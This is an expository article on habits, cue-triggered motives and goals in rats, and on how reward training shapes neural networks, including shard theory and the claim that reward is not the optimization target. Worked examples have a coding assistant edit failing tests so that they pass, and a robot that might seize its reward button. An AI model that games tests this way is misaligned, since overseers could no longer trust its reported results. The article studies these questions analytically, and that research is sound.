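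Lopez and colleagues found the same thing when they changed only how thirsty the rats were. They trained 32 very thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavored drink, then let half of them drink as much water as they liked before a test without feedback. Among the rats that got water, those that had tasted the flavored drink earlier, on days when they weren't thirsty, pressed 40% as much as in their last training session. Those that had only ever had it while thirsty pressed 107% as much. The rats that were still thirsty pressed 53% to 66% as much.

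The rats that kept pressing a lever for a drink they no longer needed had pressed it in only four training sessions, which is little time to form a habit. In a further experiment, 36 rats learned two actions that earned different drinks. Once they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on whichever action earned the drink they had tasted in that state, which shows that they knew what each action earned. The persistent rats had not learned that the drink had lost its value, which is another reason an animal can fail a devaluation test without acting from habit.

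In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues report the same pattern with hunger. After much longer training, though, full rats pressed somewhat less than hungry rats, whether or not they had eaten the food while full. Apparently a habit can weaken when the need behind it fades, even if the animal ignores the outcome's value.

Incentive learning isn't always necessary. Rats trained while thirsty and tested while hungry immediately favored the action that had earned sugar water over the one that had earned salt water. The experimenters attributed this to how unevenly hunger and thirst affect each other.

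*Motivational control of goal-directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) proposes two processes to explain the general contrast. A cue that predicts an outcome motivates the animal according to its present needs, even if it has never experienced the outcome in that state. The value that guides a goal-directed action has to be learned by experiencing the outcome in that state. Robinson and Berridge likewise think the salt rats succeeded because they had a distinctive Pavlovian cue in front of them.

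### Byrnes's explanation

Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain to help control the motives of future AI, suspects that the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning matters more to the experimenter than to the rat. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part made of inborn circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

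The learning part makes a broad prediction about how well things are going, which Byrnes calls valence. An animal acts on an idea if the idea's valence is positive. The learning part also makes many narrow predictions about the body, such as that a salty taste or nausea is coming.

A change in the body can therefore affect behavior by two routes. It can change the broad prediction, as thirst does in a rat that has learned that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. Or the narrow prediction can stay the same while the inborn circuits respond to it differently. Byrnes thinks the second route explains the salt experiment. The lever made the rats expect salt both before and after the injections, but after them, an inborn rule that salt is good when the body is short of it made the lever attractive. In the thirst experiments, thinking about the lever didn't produce a strong enough expectation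 of drinking to reach the inborn circuits, so the rats could rely only on their experience.

Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference. The salt water arrived as soon as the lever retracted, but a rat working for sugar water had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and push open a flap. Perhaps narrow predictions fade over a few seconds and a few extra steps, while the broad one extends much further into the future.

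An experiment by Balleine fits this idea. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap to the food tray. Rats that had learned while full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. So hunger directly affected the last step but not the earlier one. The smell of food at the flap may explain this, but according to Byrnes, a more systematic experiment in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered less for the steps closest to the food.

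Byrnes also retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon, and he felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. In a note from January 2026, Byrnes admits that the timing idea oversimplifies such cases. After gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy just thinking about it, so some bodily predictions must reach further than the timing idea allows.

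The rats' behavior is well documented, but the division of the brain, the two routes and the role of timing are Byrnes's hypotheses. Byrnes isn't certain that the salt rats used the narrow route. They may have occasionally been slightly short of salt while growing up and eaten faintly salty food at those times, which would have given them a little of the experience that the experiment was supposed to rule out.

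Something similar may have happened with sugar water. When experimenters used a weaker solution, thirsty rats favored it without any special preparation. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that this solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

A researcher could test the timing idea by leaving a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the salt. If Byrnes is right, the sudden attraction should be much weaker.

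If Byrnes is right that the attraction depends on an inborn rule about salt, then evolution supplied an essential part of the motive, and training a neural network with rewards wouldn't automatically supply anything similar. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cue-triggered motives exist, but much weaker evidence that reward alone can create them.

### How a cue-triggered motive differs from a habit

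Berridge and colleagues call the lever's new attraction *incentive salience*, or *cue-triggered wanting*. It is a surge of motivation that a cue produces by itself, drawing the animal to the cue and to the reward it signals. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's attraction. Toates added in the 1980s that the effect depends on the state of the body, so a cue for food is more tempting to a hungry animal than to a full one.

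Zhang and colleagues put this into an equation for the motivational value of a cue:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here *rₜ* is the learned value of the immediate reward, *V(sₜ₊₁)* is the learned value of what comes next, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The new term, *κ*, represents the state of the body. When *κ* is 1, the body is in the same state as during learning and the cue has its learned value. In other states, *r̃* is either *rₜ* × *κ* or *rₜ* + log *κ*.

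Multiplying the learned value by *κ* works for hunger, which makes a good thing better. It fails for salt because the learned value is negative, so a large *κ* would make the lever even more repulsive. Adding ln *κ* instead can make the value positive. If the rat has learned a value of −1.3 and *κ* rises to 5, the new value is −1.3 + ln 5, or about +0.3.

Each appetite has its own *κ*, so the rats' interest in the sugar lever stayed the same. The equation describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it, because it doesn't specify how the brain picks out the cues that a lack of salt should affect. The rat has to remember which lever meant salt, and a cached value would not contain that information because it records only how good or bad things have been.

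The rats' behavior at the salt lever was not a habit either, because they had practiced turning away from it and now approached it. A habit ties a cue to one practiced movement, while cue-triggered wanting can lead to different movements depending on what is available. In one experiment, a cue for sugar water led rats to drink more of it from a dispenser they had never used with that cue.

Byrnes describes a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas. In a simplified version, some rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water free, while others pressed for plain water and got salt water free. When the experimenters gave all the rats a salt appetite and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. Rats that had tasted more salt water during training pressed more. Byrnes thinks being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and the lever was an obvious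 thing to press.

For half of the rats, the lever had never produced any salt, so an animal choosing the best means to an end would have left it alone. A cue can therefore provide a motive without providing a good plan. To show that an agent has a context-dependent goal, an experimenter needs evidence both that the cue switches on the motive and that the agent then pursues the outcome sensibly.

Behavior that depends on a cue may therefore still be directed at a goal. Even if a coding assistant edits tests only when it sees one fail, the failing test may activate a goal of getting a passing result.

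### Cues that increase pressing for food

Researchers usually measure a cue's effect on other actions with *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. An animal learns that a sound predicts food. In separate sessions, without the sound, it learns to press a lever for food. When the experimenter later plays the sound with the lever present, the animal presses more. It has never practiced pressing during the sound, so the sound can't be triggering a learned habit of pressing.

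The effect can be general, where the cue increases pressing even for a different food, or specific, where it favors the action that earns the same food. *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (2022) tested the specific form with one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar water, and used a clicker and a noise to each signal one of the foods. As the title indicates, being full affects the two forms differently.

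If the cue works by making the animal want the food, its effect should shrink when the animal has had enough of that food. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (2022), 16 rats had an hour to eat as much as they liked of one of two foods. They then pressed the lever for that food less in a nine-minute test without feedback. The researchers played the cues immediately afterward and found that filling up had disrupted the specific effect. This suggests that the cue's influence depended on how much the rats valued the food at the time.

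The result was different in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating* (2023), in which human participants filled up on a highly palatable food. With no cue on the screen, they pressed 5.9 times per trial for that food and 8.3 times for a plainer one. But a cue for the palatable food increased its share of their presses, compared with a cue that signaled no reward. The effect was similar in people who binged and people who didn't.

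The cue might have made people want a food they had just had enough of, or it might only have reminded them of the matching key. They may also not have been very full. They still pressed for the food at a fair rate without any cue, so it had lost only some of its value.

Animals also differ in how strongly cues attract them. When a lever signals food, some rats go to the lever and others go to where the food will arrive, much like the pigeons in Lesaint and colleagues' account. In *Dynamic Encoding of Incentive Salience in the Ventral Pallidum*, Ahrens, Ferguson and colleagues (2018) found that this also depends on the kind of cue. They used a lever and a tone that predicted identical food. Some rats approached the lever and others went to the food site, but every rat went to the food site in response to the tone. A rat that ignores a lever may therefore still want the food it signals.

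In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, both types of rats became attracted to the salt lever. The researchers suggest this was because the salt water arrived directly in the mouth, so the rats had no food site to go to instead.

### Drug cues, craving and relapse

Cue-triggered wanting is the basis of an influential theory of addiction, according to which repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems more reactive, so cues for the drug produce stronger and stronger wanting. People may then crave a drug that they no longer enjoy much and have decided to give up.

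Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment designed to separate wanting from prediction and pleasure. Rats received an early cue, then a later cue, then sugar. The early cue gave the most advance information, but the rats approached the sugar dish most during the later one. Repeated doses of amphetamine, a single dose just before the test, or both increased the response of ventral pallidum neurons to the later cue more than to the early cue or the sugar itself. This is what one would expect if the drug increased wanting without making the sugar more predictable or more enjoyable.

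In people, the largest recent meta-analysis combined 237 studies with 51,788 participants to test whether responses to drug cues, or reported craving, predicted later drug use or relapse. Its results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of later drug use double with each one-unit increase in the measure, and a ratio of 1 means there is no relationship.

| Measured first | Studies | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
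|---|---|---|
| Exposure to drug cues or neutral cues | 34 | 2.28 (1.88–2.76) |
| Response of the body or brain to drug cues | 25 | 2.15 (1.62–2.86) |
| Craving reported in response to drug cues | 58 | 3.01 (2.50–3.63) |
| Craving reported without drug cues | 166 | 2.16 (1.98–2.37) |

Overall the odds ratio was 2.05, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The relationship is real but weak, and many people who crave a drug do not go on to take it. It was weaker for relapse (1.72) than for drug use in general (2.56), and weaker a day or more later than on the same day. Studies with striking results are also more likely to be published, and a statistical correction for this reduced the overall odds ratio to 1.31.

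Most of these numbers are correlations. People with more severe addictions may both crave more and use more, without the craving causing the use. Cue-exposure experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can assign people to see drug cues or neutral ones, though they can't assign people to crave a drug.

Other reviews are more cautious. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse*, which covered 45 studies of people in treatment published between 2000 and 2023, found only tentative signs that craving predicts relapse. *Parameter Space and Potential for Biomarker Development* (2024) reported that 25 years of brain-imaging studies of responses to drug cues had produced no measure approved for use in treatment or in developing treatments.

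The craving results fit the idea that drug cues produce a motive, but they don't rule out habit. A smoker who lights a cigarette after dinner without noticing is probably acting out of habit. Another smoker might not think about cigarettes all evening until a friend lights one, then find their own packet empty and drive to a shop. A cue started both sequences, but only the second smoker had to work out how to get a cigarette. A study that records only whether people smoked would miss this difference.

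## Learning rules that do and do not keep track of outcomes

A devaluation experiment can show whether an animal's action depends on the current value of its outcome, but not what the animal stored when it learned the action. To explain the results, researchers have borrowed reinforcement learning rules, which specify exactly what a learner stores. Three of these rules give different results in a simple case. A rat presses a lever 50 times, and each press delivers a pellet worth 1. Then, away from the lever, the pellets make the rat sick, and their value falls to −1. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) used the same two values in their simulations in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*.

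### Three rules for one lever

A learner with a *cached value* keeps a single number, *Q*, for how good pressing has been, and corrects it after every press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here *r* is the reward the press just brought, and *α*, the learning rate, determines how far one reward moves the estimate. The difference *r* − *Q* is the *reward prediction error*. If *α* is 0.1 and *Q* starts at 0, *Q* reaches about 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50. It stays at 0.995 when the pellets become repulsive, because *Q* does not record that the reward came from pellets. The sickness can affect *Q* only once a press delivers a pellet that the rat now dislikes. The first such pellet lowers *Q* to about 0.80, and the seventh brings it below zero. In a test without feedback, *r* is 0 for every rat, so *Q* declines just as fast in rats that still like the pellets.

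A *planner* stores two separate facts, that pressing leads to a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. It combines them when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

*T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the learned probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*. *V*(*s′*) is the value of the outcome there or, if the animal still has to act, the value of its best next action. The sum is over every situation *s′* that might come next. In the example, pressing always leads to a pellet, so once the rat has learned that pellets are worth −1, the planner computes a value of −1 for pressing, without the rat having to press again.

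A *value-free* learner stores only how consistently the rat has pressed in this situation. After each press, its habit strength *H* changes by this rule:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The equation for *H* does not include reward. With *α* at 0.1, *H*, like *Q*, is about 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50, but the two match only because each pellet is worth 1. If each pellet were worth 0.2, *Q* would level off at 0.2 while *H* would still approach 1.

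| What guides pressing | After 50 good pellets | Pellets now bad, no new presses | After 7 presses that deliver bad pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 0.995 | 0.995 | −0.05 |
| Planner | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Habit strength | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

Researchers call cached-value learning *model-free* and planning *model-based*, where a model is learned knowledge of what leads to what.

A rat that relied only on a cached value would ignore devaluation after brief training as well as after long training. After 10 presses its *Q* would be 0.65, and making the pellets repulsive would not change it. The same is true of *H*. Real rats with little training do press less after devaluation, so a cached value alone can't explain why they stop responding to it after long training. A theory of habits also needs a planner that controls behavior early on, and a reason for control to pass to something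 else.

### When should an animal stop planning?

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain runs a planner and a cache side by side and uses the estimate from whichever is more certain. In their model, each system keeps a range of plausible values for every action, and a narrower range means more certainty.

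Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the cache's because the planner learns more from each experience. Suppose the rat has to press the lever and then go to a food tray. One rewarded trial immediately improves the planner's estimates for both actions. In the cache, the reward first raises the value of going to the tray, and that value passes back to pressing the lever only on later trials.

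With practice the cache catches up with the planner, but two assumptions keep the estimates of both from becoming completely certain. The world may change, so old experience gradually counts for less, and each step of planning adds some noise. Pressing the lever is one step further from the food than visiting the tray. In the simulations, the noise from that extra step was enough to give the cache control of pressing after long training, while the planner kept control of tray visits. Rats behave similarly, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence about the tray less persuasive.

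The theory also explains why rats with two actions for two foods remain goal-directed. Their experience is spread over more situations, so the cache has less recent evidence about each one. Daw and colleagues also suggest that incentive learning works by making the planner's estimates more certain. When a rat tastes a drink in a new bodily state, the planner's estimate of the drink's value becomes more certain, so the planner controls behavior instead of the cache. The usual account is that the taste teaches the planner what the drink is worth in that state. If Daw and colleagues are right, rats with a disabled caching system shouldn't need the taste.

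A lot depends on the assumption about noise. Without it, the planner would presumably stay ahead, since it uses experience more efficiently.

Keramati and colleagues instead assume that planning is accurate but slow. An animal should then plan only if the information is worth the delay:

VPI(a) > R̄τ

*VPI*(*a*), the value of perfect information, is how much the animal can expect to gain from knowing exactly what action *a* is worth. *R̄* is the average reward it earns per unit of time, and *τ* is the time that planning takes, so *R̄τ* is the reward it gives up by planning. Exact knowledge is useful only if it might change the choice. If the cached estimate for pressing is between 0.8 and 1 and the estimate for the alternative is between 0.2 and 0.4, improving either one is unlikely to change the choice.

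Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated animal was still planning, and devaluation immediately cut its probability of pressing to 50%, no higher than its probability of choosing the alternative. After 240 trials, devaluation didn't change its pressing at first, because it had stopped planning after about 100 trials.

But later in the test it became goal-directed again. With no food arriving, the average reward fell, so taking time to plan meant giving up less reward, and the cached values of the two actions moved closer together. An overtrained rat should therefore keep pressing early in a long test and respond to the devaluation later. This would be unusual, because the gap between valued and devalued pressing is more often widest at the start.

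The two theories also make different predictions about animals that can choose between two levers. According to Keramati and colleagues, the choice stays goal-directed only if the two foods are about equally good, because the ranges of plausible values keep overlapping. If one food is clearly better, a habit should form. In Daw and colleagues' theory, the relative value of the foods makes no difference. An experiment with one good food and one mediocre one could test these predictions.

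Some independent evidence supports the idea that planning takes time. Rats at a junction in a maze often look back and forth before choosing a direction, and do so less after long practice. But neither theory readily explains why an unexpected meal of an unrelated food, just before the test, made Bouton's well-practiced rats goal-directed again, since the rats learned nothing about the lever from the meal.

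### Strengthening an action by repeating it

Both theories treat a habit as a cached value. The neuroscientists Kevin Miller and Amitai Shenhav and the psychologist Elliot Ludvig proposed that a habit can form without one. On their account, a rat first presses a lever because it wants food, and every press raises *H*, the strength of the habit. Eventually the lever triggers pressing because pressing is what the rat usually does there. The habit doesn't depend on the food's value, so devaluing the food doesn't weaken it.

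Repetition alone can't explain habit formation, because rats press more on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, yet they form habits sooner on interval schedules. Value-free models therefore also include a mechanism that sets how much control the habit gets, and that mechanism has to account for the difference between the schedules.

A rule like this would need a teaching signal that depends on what the animal did, regardless of whether the action was rewarded. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for one in mice. The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to the left or right port for a drink. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region at the back that the mice needed for this task, and compared it with dopamine in the ventral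 striatum.

Dopamine tracked reward in the ventral striatum. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse moved toward the opposite side of its body, and a larger or smaller drink than expected made no significant difference. This response shrank as the mice learned which way to move after each sound. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice for the same sound, and larger when the researchers replaced the familiar sound with white noise. An *action prediction error* should behave this way, because it is the gap between what the animal did and what it was expected to do in that situation, or 1 − *H* in the value-free rule.

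The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose one direction. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that direction. Their choices were not biased on the stimulated trials themselves, so the stimulation was not simply pushing them to one side. Stimulation when the outcome arrived did not change their choices, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. The stimulation evidently strengthened the link between a sound and a movement without being rewarding.

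In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a value-free learner on its own never mastered the task. It started by choosing at random, so it learned to keep choosing at random. When combined with a reward-driven learner, it sped up learning once the choices had become consistent. This fits what happened when the researchers silenced neurons in the tail of the striatum in mice. Silencing hardly affected the mice's choices early in training, but its effect began to grow consistently once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

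This is good evidence for a signal that reinforces repetition. It is less direct evidence about habits in the devaluation test, because the stimulation experiments measured how mice chose between ports, not whether they would keep working for a drink they no longer wanted. Action prediction errors also don't account for all the dopamine in that region, because threatening stimuli cause its release there too.

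Besides updating cached values, dopamine may help animals learn what leads to what, which they need to know in order to plan. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in two other parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the rats.

### Why the salt lever is a problem for caching

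The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever could not have been using a simple cached value. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a value would have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt water in their new state and liked it. They approached the lever before that. Zhang and colleagues mention similar results with flavors. Rats that lacked salt sought out and drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once been mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any.

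One explanation is that Pavlovian learning can be model-based. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) illustrates this with the salt experiment. The lever makes the rat expect salt, and the rat values salt according to its current needs.

Millidge and colleagues show that a more elaborate cache could also do it. Their learner keeps a separate cached value for each kind of reward and adds them up according to what the body currently needs:

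V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

*Vᵢ*(*x*) is the cached value of situation *x* for reward type *i*, such as food or water, and *mᵢ* is the animal's current need for that type. Each cached value has its own prediction error. Suppose the salt lever has a cached salt value of 1, and the need for salt is −1 in a normal rat and +1 in a salt-deprived rat. The lever's total value then goes from −1 to +1 as soon as the rat becomes salt-deprived. The sugar lever's value stays the same because the need for sugar hasn't changed.

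The evidence that brains work this way is preliminary. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that seven responded differently to value depending on whether a picture signaled juice or banana. The model can also revalue only the kinds of reward that it tracks separately. A rat with one cache for all food could eat less when full, but it would need a separate cache for each food to stop working for grain pellets while still working for sugar pellets.

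So an agent could pass a devaluation test without looking ahead step by step, but it has to keep track of which outcome made an action good. An agent that acts on cached values could even pass if it updates them using simulated experience. In a design called Dyna, the learner uses its knowledge of what leads to what to imagine taking an action, then corrects the cached value as if the result had been real. In the lever example, seven imagined presses after the sickness would push *Q* below zero, just as seven real ones would.

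### The update that trains a network

Developers often use a *policy gradient* to train a neural network with rewards. The network's weights, written *θ*, determine its policy π(a | s). After the network acts and receives a score, the basic update is:

θ ← θ + αA ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction to change the weights to make the action just taken more probable in that situation. *A*, the *advantage*, is how much better the score was than expected. The update makes the action more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Practical methods add refinements, such as limits on how much the policy can change at once.

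For example, a coding assistant that sees a failing test might be equally likely to fix the code or edit the test. In a simple model, it has one adjustable number for each action, and the difference between the two numbers sets the probabilities. If it edits the test and the test passes, *A* is 1. The update then raises the number for editing by *αA*(1 − π), which is 0.05 when *α* is 0.1 and π is 0.5. It lowers the number for fixing the code by the same amount, so the probability of editing rises from 50% to about 52.5%.

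The factor 1 − π measures how unexpected the action was, much like 1 − *H* in the value-free rule. But here the factor is multiplied by the advantage, so repetition does not strengthen an action that does no better than expected.

The update depends on the outcome only through the number *A*. It would be the same if the assistant had earned the score by pleasing a user or through an error in the grading software. The two adjusted numbers don't record that editing was good because the test passed. If passing tests later became worthless, those numbers would stay the same, and the assistant would edit as often as before.

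Training by reward can produce more than the habits in this example, which has only two adjustable numbers. A real network has a great many weights, and they take part in whatever calculation leads to the action. The update strengthens that calculation, whether it is a reflex triggered by the words "test failed" or a prediction that editing will make the test pass. The network can therefore learn to work out why an action is rewarded even if the update does not record the reason.

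### Networks that learn to plan

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an early example, a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries information from each step to the next. The researchers used a model-free policy-gradient method to train it on the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from caching.

In their version, the network first chose between two actions. One usually led to place X and the other usually led to place Y, but each led to the other place a quarter of the time. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the place with the higher rate changed at random between episodes. Cached-value learners and planners respond differently to a reward that follows an unusual transition. Suppose the network chooses the action that usually leads to Y, but lands in X and gets a reward. A cached-value learner becomes more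 likely to repeat that action, while a planner switches to the other one because it usually leads to X.

The network switched, and its choices fit the pattern that researchers normally take as a sign of planning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that slow training of the weights can produce a network that learns quickly from new rewards while its weights stay fixed, because its changing activity works like a second, faster learning process. Something similar may happen in mice. When mice had to keep relearning which choice was rewarded, they relied on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex to learn from one session to the next, but on its ongoing activity to learn within a session.

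The pattern of choices has possible explanations other than planning, as *Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledges. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) argues that the activity of such networks represents beliefs about which task they are in. A network could infer from recent rewards that X is probably the good place in this episode, then produce the response that training had attached to that belief. It wouldn't have to predict where each action leads, since the transition probabilities were the same in every episode. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell this apart from planning.

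Two studies from 2025 examined networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Both studies used a kind of recurrent network that does several rounds of internal computation before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity. For each square on the board, the classifiers predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes the network replaced a blocked route with another. Its plans improved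 when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

To test whether these plans controlled the moves, Bush and colleagues altered the activity to represent a longer route than the network would normally take. In levels with a long and a short path for the player, changing the final layer made the network solve the level by the long path 98.8% of the time. In levels with a long and a short route for a box, the figure was 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. Rewriting the routes should not have redirected the player so reliably if they were only a by-product of decisions the network made in some other way.

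*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the procedure to individual weights in a similar network. Some parts of the network hold the planned direction of movement at each square. The connections between them extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the move, so they contain part of a model of what each action does. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. Repeatedly wiping the memory of the 59 parts that hold the plan lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 parts.

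The network's learned preferences didn't quite match its reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, so shorter solutions scored higher. But the activity that represents a route doesn't get weaker as the route gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because that one connects box and target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one.

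These results show that a model-free update can produce planning as well as cached responses. They don't show how common such planning is. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Neither study made the outcome worthless. A target square was always worth filling, and in Taufeeque and colleagues' network, connections that are fixed after training start planning a route when a target appears. If one target stopped earning reward but looked the same, the network would presumably keep planning routes to it. The network in the two-step task, however, had to keep track of which place was currently worth reaching, because that changed from one episode to the next. Training by reward may therefore make a network flexible about how it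 reaches an outcome without making it sensitive to whether the outcome is still worth reaching.

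## The proposal that reward training builds motives tied to situations

The policy-gradient update does not determine whether a trained network will have one goal everywhere or many motives, each active only in some situations. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, the idea that reward builds many separate motives in people, and probably in AI systems too. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research center where Turner was a postdoc, describes human values as *shards*, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts.

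### How a baby comes to want juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random. Eventually some juice reaches its tongue, and inborn circuits that respond to sugar produce a reward. The brain then strengthens the computations that ran just before the reward, such as one that moves the arm toward a pouch in view. When the baby next sees a pouch, these computations are more likely to run, and if they lead to juice again, the brain strengthens them further.

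Later rewards strengthen computations that start further from the juice, such as turning around to look for the pouch. Meanwhile the baby learns to predict what it will see and hear, so it builds a model of the world in which a pouch can be in the next room. Guessing where the pouch is also leads to juice, so reward strengthens that too. By the end the baby has a juice shard, a cluster of computations that become active in juice-related situations and steer it toward juice by various routes.

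The inborn circuits don't need to identify which computations led to the reward. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview of the idea, suggests that the brain might strengthen everything it computed in the last 30 seconds that it wasn't already computing just before. This crude rule would also strengthen random twitches, but twitches don't reliably lead to more reward, so at most they would survive as tics.

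When several shards are active, Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. An active juice shard raises the probability of plans that end in juice, according to the baby's model of the world. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay that assesses the theory one claim at a time, sets out a simpler version for a neural network. Each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it favors, and the network converts the total scores into probabilities:

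π(a | s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ bᵢ(s, a))

Here *bᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is shard *i*'s bid for action *a* in situation *s*, and it is close to zero when the situation doesn't activate that shard. The symbol ∝ means the network divides by the total over all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a child can take a pouch of juice or leave it. If only a juice shard is active, and it bids 2 for taking the pouch, the child takes it about 88% of the time. If the pouch belongs to a friend, a friendship shard, which CHAI imagines growing out of rewards such as a friend's smile, bids 3 for leaving it alone. The probability of taking the pouch then falls to about 27%, even though the juice shard still bids 2.

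The theory fits some familiar human behavior. The *Shard Theory* overview describes people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. Their other shards keep the alcohol shard inactive by steering them away from reminders of alcohol, but if they encounter one anyway, the alcohol shard can take over. Cue-triggered wanting would produce much the same pattern, so the example doesn't favor shard theory over Berridge's account.

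### Is a shard a habit or a goal?

According to the overview, the simplest shards are circuits that respond to a certain input with a fixed sequence of movements. A baby with only this kind of shard would keep grabbing at the pouch after juice had started to make it sick, which is how a habit works. Large shards can plan and anticipate what other shards will do. A child with a large juice shard might fetch a chair to reach the pouch or ask a parent for help, which is much closer to having a context-dependent goal.

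The word "shard" can cover both a reflex and a plan because the theory defines a shard by its history, roughly as a set of computations that certain contexts activate and that helped bring about reward in the past. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes two extremes that reinforcement learning might produce. In one, each action leads to a familiar situation that triggers the next action, and the agent never considers where the sequence ends. In the other, the agent predicts the results of various plans and picks the best. According to the essay, it is easier to see how a simple policy-gradient method would produce the first kind of agent, though the Sokoban networks now show that such methods can also produce planning.

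The definition doesn't predict how an agent would behave in a devaluation test. A researcher couldn't find out by turning off the reward, either. With some training methods, as the same essay notes, an agent that stopped receiving reward would stop learning and carry on as before, whether it was acting from habit or still wanted the juice.

Shard theory also has no obvious explanation for the rats that suddenly approached the salt lever. They had learned only to avoid it, so past reward can't have created the attraction. Pope and Turner give inborn circuits an important role, but mainly as the source of the rewards that strengthen computations.

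*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* reports that it is hard to derive any falsifiable prediction from the basic definition for simple reinforcement learning agents, and that Turner has said calling the idea a "theory" may have been a mistake. The more specific claims, such as that most shards are inactive most of the time, do yield predictions, but researchers would have to look inside networks to check them.

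### Does an agent come to want its reward?

Shard theory relies on Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming what the agent wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward, which strengthens thoughts such as "The pizza shop is nearby" and the expectation of a fun evening. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

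Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can, and the robot later works out what the button does. Turner doesn't expect it to seize the button, because its training has strengthened computations about trash. The robot might avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into an agent that cares about buttons and leaves trash on the floor.

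An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that the same argument supports other motives equally well. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red objects. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people don't care mainly about how many descendants they leave. The reply is a convincing argument that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but if training selects equally for these motives, the reply doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely.

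Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient training, and it may not apply to other kinds of system. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* mentions MuZero, a game-playing program that seems to search for actions with a high predicted value. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a discussion in which the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

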